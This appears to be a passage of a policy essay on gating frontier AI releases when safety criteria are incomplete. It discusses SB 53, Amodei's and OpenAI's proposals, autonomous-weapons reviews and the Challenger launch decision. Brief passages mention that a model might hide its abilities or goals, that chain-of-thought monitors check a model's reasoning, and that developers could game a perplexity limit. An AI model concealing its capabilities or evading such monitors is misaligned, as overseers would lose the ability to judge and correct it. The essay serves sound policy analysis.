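Making the review mandatory wouldn't guarantee that every model is tested before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed framework that would require a CAISI evaluation of every frontier model before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Suppose CAISI has three teams, each evaluation takes one team 25 days, and the deadline is 30 days. If five companies each submit a model in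 the same week, two of the models could be released untested.

Under that proposal, a model passes by default, whereas the default for GPT-5.6 was to withhold it from the general public until officials agreed to its release. Neither the proposed deadline nor the informal hold establishes how much danger is acceptable, but the hold gives the government time to work that out.

### California holds developers to their own words

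California leaves most of the criteria to developers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier safety framework. The framework must cover how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses them. The state can seek a penalty of up to \$1 million per violation. No official has to approve a release, so the law is a weaker gate than even the voluntary review in Washington turned out to be.

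The approach guarantees that there is always some text to check, but it also gives developers a reason to keep that text vague. Suppose a company adopts the trial from the start of this account, with its limit of 10 percentage points, and its model's result is 11. Releasing the model would clearly break the company's framework. A competitor that promised only to hold back models that "significantly help" novices could get the same result and argue that 11 points isn't significant.

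Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi takes this as evidence that the company will write one document for the law and another "for real". A more innocent explanation is that a company may set itself more ambitious goals if it faces no penalty for missing them. Either way, the state can enforce only the promises in the legal document. thezvi also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game.

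*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives a more hopeful account. It presents SB 53 as a response to a dilemma in which governments may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence for public bodies to verify. The early disclosures should help legislators write better rules.

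The report lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California must make at the start. This choice matters most for checking compliance, because an inspector can't verify a promise that includes no measurable standard. The report also recommends that California strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Otherwise, a developer could publish an exact test that no one else could run. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so a low standard of detail in California could easily spread.

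### Autonomous weapons and "appropriate" judgment

The US Defense Department has used a deliberately vague criterion for autonomous weapons since 2012. Its Directive 3000.09 requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Certain weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding.

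Under the January 2023 edition, the department's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second.

| Subject | What the first review can check | What the second review can check |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Whether the design includes the controls that commanders will need | Whether operators can use those controls, given their training and procedures |
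| Limits on an attack | Whether the design would stop or ask the operator if it can't stay within the intended time and area | Whether it did so in realistic tests |
| Reliability | Whether the test plans are adequate | Whether the results are good enough |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A further legal review before fielding |

For example, a hypothetical drone searches four square kilometres for 20 minutes and attacks any missile launcher it recognises. Reviewers can first confirm that the design has a timer and a boundary. At the second review, they can learn from trials that the drone stopped at the boundary in 198 of 200 flights. But at neither review can they determine from the directive whether 20 minutes without a human decision is appropriate, or whether two failures in 200 are too many.

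The vague wording has an advantage here, because any single limit for all weapons would be wrong for some of them. Twenty minutes might be reasonable over open sea and reckless over a town. But by the second review the department has paid for the weapon, so rejecting it is harder, as with a finished reactor. Recording a limit for that particular drone at the first review would help.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the reviews for urgent military need. Since the end of 2023, the law has required the department to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, which makes it harder to relax the rule quietly. These notices don't show how reviewers interpret the rule in individual cases.

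### Amodei's plan for legislation

On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed new gates with most of the criteria still to be written.

Amodei called his proposal "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". Developers would assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test it, and evaluators with employee-like access would work inside every frontier company. Developers could not use a new model to help improve its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic had adopted for itself.

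Finally, Amodei proposes that the government block models that reach capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile Hot Air opinion piece with a detailed summary, reports that he named CAISI as a suitable agency to set the thresholds. The government could block a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if the model posed no imminent danger.

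This is a stronger gate than the one in SB 53, because the developer would no longer choose its own limit. But CAISI would have to find measures that Anthropic couldn't find for several of its own thresholds. The waiting period looks easier to enforce, but it applies only to a "significantly more capable" model, so a developer could try to avoid it by making several smaller improvements.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports several objections, including one from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project. They argued that case-by-case regulation will fail because nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. A review could then give dangerous work official approval. Their objection is strong for loss of control, where a model might hide its abilities or goals, but weaker for cyberattacks, where testers can at least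 watch a model try to break into a system.

Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thought the proposed waiting periods were too short. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI and a temporary pause on advanced AI development until federal rules exist. The ban would still need a test for when a system surpasses human intellectual abilities. Officials could impose the pause without measuring danger, but they would have to decide which development counts as advanced.

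Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with much of the essay but doubted that Anthropic would support such a law. He said the only bill the company's lobbyists had promoted would have restricted the government's power to block models except in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Such a restriction conflicts directly with the last of Amodei's principles.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wanted any federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed. The prospects for a law may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House could still be unfriendly to one.

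### OpenAI's limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed "evolving limits" on how much more intelligent AI may become than people. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI suggested measuring capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations.

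Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$, its log-perplexity over $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i.$$

A lower value means better predictions. OpenAI's figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the probability its models typically gave the right token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to more than 45%.

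OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that most of a model's abilities come from learning to predict a huge body of text. He expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but didn't know what they would be and warned that developers might not be testing for them. The best argument for perplexity is that a limit on general ability doesn't require anyone to list the dangers first, whereas a test for biological weapons can only find that one danger.

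Scores per token are hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with total $-\sum \ln p_i = 1{,}040$, but one company's system divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,600. Their scores are 0.80 and 0.65, so a limit of 0.68 would stop only the second company. Dividing by the number of words instead would give both models the same score. OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments weren't hard, which seems right for tokens, but the companies would also have to agree on which text to use.

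A more serious objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki acknowledged this: step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its perplexity score. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's own graph, despite being almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 might have allowed nearly everything OpenAI did until late 2025.

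In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the size of this gap from models that anyone can download, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held under a limit, a year's normal progress would take about two years (1.3 to 2.9 across the interval). Ivanov cautions that the result may not transfer to the leading private models. Companies would also put more effort into other kinds of training if pretraining were capped, so the slowdown could be smaller.

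Developers might game the limit too. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought a company could easily worsen its model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities it cared about. Davidmanheim agreed that sabotaging the score on a known dataset would be trivial, but thought most other plausible measures were even easier to game. An outside tester with a secret text could make cheating harder, though the company would have to give that tester access to the model before training it further.

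These faults make perplexity a poor measure of whether a model is safe, but a sudden improvement could still trigger a review before anyone knows which new abilities to test. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track, and thezvi thinks the change between a company's successive models is informative even if companies can't yet compare their scores with each other.

The developer would then need a criterion for continuing. Pachocki's example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He set no first limit or date, and OpenAI hasn't specified how much bad behaviour a new monitor must catch. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. A company that reached the limit would therefore have to wait indefinitely or decide for itself that its monitoring was good enough.

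## How should a gate be set while its criteria are incomplete?

A gate's designer can settle many questions before anyone knows the missing limit, such as who will judge the evidence, what happens if the evidence is inconclusive, and how many people the first approval may expose to the system. It's best to settle them early, because by launch day everyone can tell which side each choice would favour.

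### Review the specification first

The specification should pass its own review before the system does. If a board finds in March that a requirement has no limit, the developer has until its September release to propose and defend one. If the board doesn't find the gap until September, it has to delay the release or guess at a limit.

This review can be short. The first question in O'Reilly's *Appendix A. Evidence Evaluation Framework*, part of a book on systems engineering, is whether the key performance parameters are in clear, comprehensive and concise terms that the system's users understand. It helps to involve the users. In the spacecraft example, a station operator worried about exhaust could have corrected the engineers' reading of "a safe distance" in a minute.

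Users often can't say what they want from a system until they have tried one. Barry Boehm and three colleagues describe this "I'll know it when I see it" problem in *The Incremental Commitment Spiral Model* (2014). In the 1970s Boehm led much of the work on rules at the defence contractor TRW that put requirements before design. But when he tried to persuade TRW's project teams in the 1980s to build prototypes of their screens and controls, they objected that a prototype was a solution and the requirements weren't finished yet.

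The objection that people must use a system before they can specify it applies more to features than to dangers. A pilot may need to try a cockpit display before she knows what it should show, but nobody needs a prototype to decide that it mustn't freeze during a landing. Some dangers do appear only in use, so the board should review the specification again at each later gate.

### Count missing evidence as a risk

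At each gate, the board should ask only questions that someone could answer by then. The Incremental Commitment Spiral Model organises a whole project around this idea. Boehm published the original spiral model in 1988, and a committee of the National Academies drew on it in 2007 for an "incremental commitment model" for systems that depend heavily on people. Boehm has compared the approach to stud poker, in which a player pays a little to see the next card and can then fold.

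Many engineers, including those at the Space and Missile Systems Center, want reviews to be triggered by project events rather than fixed dates. Boehm, Lane and colleagues (2012) argue in *A Data Item Description for System Feasibility Evidence* that this isn't enough, because a board that waits for the design documents may receive hundreds of pages of diagrams and still have no reason to believe the design would work.

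They want the developer to deliver evidence that a system built to the design would meet its requirements within the budget and schedule. The evidence can come from prototypes, simulations, benchmarks or earlier experience. Independent experts then check whether the assumptions are realistic, the test scenarios are representative, and the developer has covered the important abnormal conditions.

To produce this evidence in time, the team first identifies which gaps would be critical to the programme. It compares ways of filling each gap, plans the work, and tries out its methods before the review. The evidence has its own milestones, and the project manager tracks it like any other deliverable. Ordinary contracts often make such evidence optional, and a hurried team leaves it out.

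If some evidence is still missing at the review, the board counts the gap as a risk. It then has four possible verdicts.

| Remaining risk | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Negligible | The project can merge phases and move faster |
| Acceptable | The project enters the next phase |
| High but addressable | The project goes back and does more work |
| Too high and unaddressable | The project changes its scope or priorities, or stops |

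This scale improves on the Air Force's catch-all "contingent approval", but somebody still has to decide how large a risk the missing evidence represents. A developer could rate an untested danger "moderate", attach a plan and proceed, much as a NASA project can carry a TBD through most of its reviews. The independent experts are the main protection against this.

Pearson illustrates the model with an invented drone programme. After an impressive demonstration, a government decides to spend \$1 billion over 40 months on a system that lets one operator control four drones. At the preliminary design review, the contractor can't show how the system would cope with a network failure or a lost drone. The customers have no face-saving way to declare the review a failure, so they declare it passed. The programme takes 80 months and costs \$3 billion, and each operator controls one drone.

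In the alternative version, the government spends \$25 million on simulated prototypes from four competitors and \$75 million on physical tests with three of them. By then it has spent a tenth of the budget and knows that one operator can't safely control four drones. It then pays for two more advanced prototypes and builds a system with one operator per drone, spending \$1 billion in total over 42 months.

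The writers chose both endings, so the story explains the method without showing that it works. Data from two large projects at TRW supports one part of it. On those projects, 20% of the problems accounted for 80% of the rework cost, and the worst ones involved abnormal conditions such as network failures and extra-long messages. A reviewer with only an hour should probably spend it on what happens when things go wrong.

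The model also takes a lot of work to apply. Boehm, Lane and Koolmanojwong (2009), in *A Risk-Driven Process Decision Table to Guide System Development Rigor*, concede that its general form is "rather complex" and identify twelve common risk patterns to make it easier to use. The 2012 presentation claims a high return on the extra work only for high-risk projects. A team of five building a booking website could reasonably skip most of that work.

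### Challenger and the burden of proof

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster, and the engineers feared that cold would make the rings too stiff to seal in time. The forecast for the launch was about 26°F (−3°C). They recommended waiting until the rings reached 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any previous flight. NASA launched anyway. A joint failed and all seven people on board died.

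NASA had no launch criterion for the temperature of the booster joints. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall centre, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that Thiokol was in effect proposing one "on the eve of launch", after 24 successful flights without it.

The boosters were specified for 40 to 90°F, but Mulloy applied the lower limit to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, objected that so much propellant insulates itself, so hours of extreme cold would change its average temperature by only a few degrees. On Mulloy's reading, the boosters could meet the limit however cold the seals were.

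The data on the seals was inconclusive. The worst leak of hot gas past them was on the 53°F flight, but gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concern when asked. Mulloy could point to two tests in which an O-ring worked at 30°F, although neither used a real joint. NASA officials later said they had rejected the engineers' advice because the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

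Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer, took about thirty, then overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, had presented the original advice against launching but changed his mind during the break. He told the Commission that Thiokol normally had to prove it was ready to fly, but that evening "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". They couldn't prove the motor would fail, so they gave in. Lund said he realised only days later that the roles had switched.

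Before the Challenger launch, the default had changed from holding to launching without anyone deciding to change it. The evidence didn't show whether the seals would fail, so the launch went ahead. If the default had still been to hold, Thiokol's engineers could have stopped it with the same charts.

A better analysis might have settled it too. The managers had looked only at flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear pattern. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones is

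$$\binom{7}{4}\Big/\binom{24}{4} = \frac{35}{10{,}626} \approx \frac{1}{304}.$$

This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line comes from the same data. It would still have been a good reason to wait. But nobody made the comparison that night, and a gate has to work even when tired people overlook something.

The lack of a criterion also affected what people reported. On the morning of the launch, a team checking for ice measured about 25°F on one booster and 8°F near the bottom of the other. They didn't report the readings because no launch criterion covered surface temperature. The night before, Mulloy had called Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, to warn him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering some booster parts and parachutes. An advisory criterion covered the weather in the recovery area. Mulloy didn't mention the argument over engineers'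 fears about the seals, which he considered a matter for his own level.

The Commission blamed Thiokol's management for reversing its advice to please a major customer, and Marshall's for keeping problems to itself. *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a book by the sociologist Diane Vaughan that Aerossurance discusses in *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, has a different emphasis. It argues that the managers mostly followed NASA's rules, and that years of accepting damaged seals had made the damage seem normal. If she is right, more conscientious managers might have made the same decision, and the rules needed a better default.

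NASA could have written one without knowing the temperature at which a seal fails:

> Hold the launch if any booster joint will be colder than the coldest joint in a successful full-scale motor test. Only the head of the shuttle programme may waive this rule, in writing, after hearing from the engineers who object.

The coldest such test Mulloy knew of was at 40°F, so this rule would have stopped the launch. Mulloy worried that a 53°F limit could hold up the shuttle until April. But the delay would probably have been short, since Thiokol had first suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon, and a few days earlier forecasters had expected temperatures in the mid-sixties.

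Holding by default would stop every launch if any doubt were enough, because there is always another doubt to raise. The rule above avoids this because people can check whether the joint is inside the tested range. An AI company that applies a precautionary rule also needs a condition that people can check.

### Make it hard to close an open item on paper

NASA had already listed the seals as an open problem. In mid-1985, engineers found that the main O-ring in one nozzle joint had never sealed and that hot gas had eroded the backup. Mulloy responded with a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, this was supposed to block flights until someone had resolved the problem or could explain why it wouldn't occur on the next flight. He then waived the constraint for six launches in a row, and the senior officials who approved the launches didn't know it existed.

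The open item's owner could cancel its consequence himself. One remedy would be to require approval from one level higher for each further waiver. The project manager could sign the first, but the programme manager would have to sign the second and the head of spaceflight the third. NASA would have to reserve this rule for faults that could destroy the vehicle, because applying it to every minor fault would soon overwhelm senior officials with paperwork.

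Deadlines can also lead people to close problems they haven't fixed. In December 1985, Marshall wanted to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote a letter giving 17 reasons to close the O-ring problem, including tests the company still planned to do. When the Commission asked why he wanted to close a problem his team was still trying to fix, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had rejected the request, but staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed five days before the launch. He said this was why it didn't come up as an open constraint in Challenger's readiness review.

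A date alone therefore encourages people to close the record. The entry should also say what evidence would close the item, who will judge that evidence, and what happens if the date passes. For an AI model, an entry might read as follows, with invented details:

The limit on how much the model may help novices with laboratory work is still an open item, provisionally set at 10 percentage points. The head of biosecurity is responsible for closing it by 1 March. This requires a trial by an outside laboratory, which also decides whether the item is closed. If it is still open after that date, no new users will be given access until it is closed.

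Under the last line, the developer loses something every day after 1 March, but existing customers can keep working. A harsher consequence, such as withdrawing the model, would put the developer under more pressure to find that the evidence was good enough, even though it might look safer.

### Release to a tenth of the users first

When criteria are incomplete, a developer can also approve less than a full release. Suppose releasing an AI model to everyone is worth 10 units per quarter. There is a 10% chance that the model is unacceptable, in which case full release also does 200 units of harm per quarter. Full release is then worth $10 - 0.1 \times 200 = -10$ per quarter on average, and holding the model is worth 0, so the developer should hold it.

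But the developer could release it to a tenth of the users for one quarter, and then to everyone for the next quarter unless someone recognises a fault. If the benefit and harm both depend on the number of users, the trial quarter is worth a tenth of −10, or −1. If people recognise an unacceptable model with probability $r$, the two quarters together are worth

$$-1 + 0.9 \times 10 - 0.1(1-r) \times 190 = 19r - 11.$$

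The 190 is the harm of an unacceptable model minus its benefit. If people recognise 80% of unacceptable models, the plan is worth +4.2, so it is better than holding. If they recognise only 30%, it is worth −5.3, so holding is better. The plan breaks even at a recognition rate of about 58%.

Starting with a small release matters as much as detecting faults. If the developer released the model to everyone in the first quarter and withdrew it after recognising a fault, the two quarters would be worth $19r - 20$, which is negative even if people recognised every fault.

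A trial that finds nothing can also be misleading. After a quarter without a recognised fault, the chance that the model is unacceptable falls from 10% to 2.2% if $r = 0.8$, but only to 7.2% if $r = 0.3$. Full release is worthwhile only below 5%, so the developer should still hold after the weaker trial. A plan to expand "unless we see a problem" makes approval the default, which is safe only if the developer would probably see a problem if there were one.

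The detection rate has to be much higher for riskier models:

| Chance that the model is unacceptable | Value of immediate full release for a quarter | Share of unacceptable models that people must recognise for the trial plan to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | −4 | 33% |
| 10% | −10 | 58% |
| 20% | −30 | 87% |
| 30% | −50 | 96% |

These results assume, among other things, that a tenth of the users cause a tenth of the harm. This may be roughly right for bad medical advice, but not for help with a biological weapon, where a single user may be enough. With 80% recognition, the plan stops being worthwhile once the trial causes more than 31% of the harm of a full release. If the trial causes as much harm as a full release, the plan is worth −10 even with perfect recognition.

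The developer can reduce the harm by choosing trustworthy users, as OpenAI did for Astra's full cyber capabilities. But trustworthy users are less likely to try things that would reveal how the model could be misused, so the detection rate may fall too. The developer could pay some of them to attack the model.

The developer also has to be able and willing to stop the release. If it publishes the model's weights, the files needed to run it, anyone can keep a copy and the release won't stay limited for long. If people recognise 80% of unacceptable models but the developer acts on only 70% of those warnings, the effective rate is 56% and the plan is worth −0.4. Slow harms cause the same difficulty, since a three-month trial won't reveal damage that takes a year to appear.

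False alarms matter less here. If the trial wrongly stops one in five acceptable models, the plan's value falls by 1.8 but is still +2.4 at 80% recognition. A developer with these numbers should be willing to stop a model on fairly weak evidence of a fault.

SEBoK's *Incremental Development Approach*, an entry in a systems engineering reference, gives a commercial reason for starting with limited capabilities, which is to get "a foot in the door" of a market. A company can have this motive alongside others. But if it released early to win customers, it will probably be slower to withdraw the product, so the people selling the product shouldn't decide whether to expand it.

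### Who decides, and what reopens the decision

Reviewers need to be independent of the schedule as well as of the developer. In Pearson's drone story, the customers work for a different organisation from the contractor, but they have promised the system to their superiors, so a failed review would embarrass them too. Thiokol's managers had a similar difficulty, because they would have had to refuse their major customer.

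However, independent reviewers usually know less. Aldrich and the other senior officials were further from the booster project than Mulloy, and none of them had heard about Thiokol's objections. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that NASA wouldn't have launched if he had known about the 53°F advice. Independent reviewers therefore need a way to hear directly from the engineers who disagree.

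An open invitation to speak isn't enough to bring out objections. At the end of the call with Thiokol, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody answered, although Boisjoly still disagreed. He told the Commission that nobody had asked for his view on the final decision, and he thought he had already done all he could. If the chair had asked each engineer by name for a written yes or no, Boisjoly's objection would have been on record for the people who approved the launch.

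The approval should also list the conditions that will reopen the review. NASA held Challenger's main readiness review on 15 January, almost two weeks before the forecast of extreme cold. On the 27th, managers asked the launch team to call if any problems arose, but each person had to decide what counted as a problem. A rule that reopened the review for any forecast outside the range of previous flights would have worked without relying on anyone's courage to speak up.

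For an AI model, the list could include a new version, access to new tools, a serious incident or the failure of an assumption in the safety case. The tests of Opus 4.6 showed that it should also include a better scaffold. Companies will object that they can't build a product on an approval that might lapse next week. The gate's rules can partly address this by specifying which uses may continue during the new review. If a model gains access to a laboratory robot, for example, the board can suspend that access and leave the chat service running.

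### The case against strict gates

Strict gates can lock in details too early. Pearson cites a study of people designing a lift, who moved back and forth between the requirements and the details of the solution. If a board freezes every number at the beginning, it discards whatever the designers learn later.

One answer is to set a range. Boehm and colleagues describe a Coast Guard contract for an object-recognition system that relied on new algorithms from university research. Nobody knew how well the algorithms would perform, so the contract set ranges for the key performance values. For a safety limit, only a higher authority should be able to lower the bottom of the range. The developer can then adjust its target as it learns, and everyone will notice if it tries to go below the range.

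Teams also work toward whatever the gate measures. In the failed version of the drone programme, hardware engineers define what data will cross each interface and take full credit for finishing the interfaces. Nobody has defined how a drone joins the network or proves its identity, but doing so would earn no further credit in the progress report. The US Navy had the same problem with its frigate documents.

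Evidence-based reviews should reduce this problem, because a prototype that crashes is harder to pass off as finished than a document. They won't remove it, because a team can choose an easy scenario for its prototype. Pearson also warns that a brilliant prototype may impress buyers too much, and that they may spend too little on evaluating it. Boehm and his colleagues say that their approach has succeeded on very large and small projects, but they developed it, and an independent comparison would be more convincing.

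Delay can do the most harm. The calculation above values holding at 0, which is plausible for a new chatbot. But suppose the new system would replace ambulance dispatch software that keeps losing calls. If the old software does more than 10 units of harm per quarter, releasing the new system to everyone at once is better than holding it or starting with a tenth, even with a 10% chance that it is unacceptable. The designer of a gate should estimate the harm from holding and choose the default accordingly. Someone other than the developer should make this estimate, because the developer will be tempted to inflate it.

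Finally, supporters of iterative development would rather build a simple version, learn from it and improve it than pass one large gate. This is compatible with GAO's advice to gain knowledge before large commitments if each version is a small commitment with its own review.

Building in steps doesn't guarantee that a team learns anything, as the slow progress of several programmes under the Pentagon's faster rules shows. GAO's cost and schedule comparisons concern its older list of practices, so they can't show how much a programme gains by iterating.

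Iteration also suits some products better than others. Software engineers can often deliver a useful part of a system and add the rest later, but, as Pearson points out, nobody can deliver a car without brakes. Although an AI model is software, its safeguards are more like the brakes, so a developer that starts with a basic version should leave out features and keep the safeguards.
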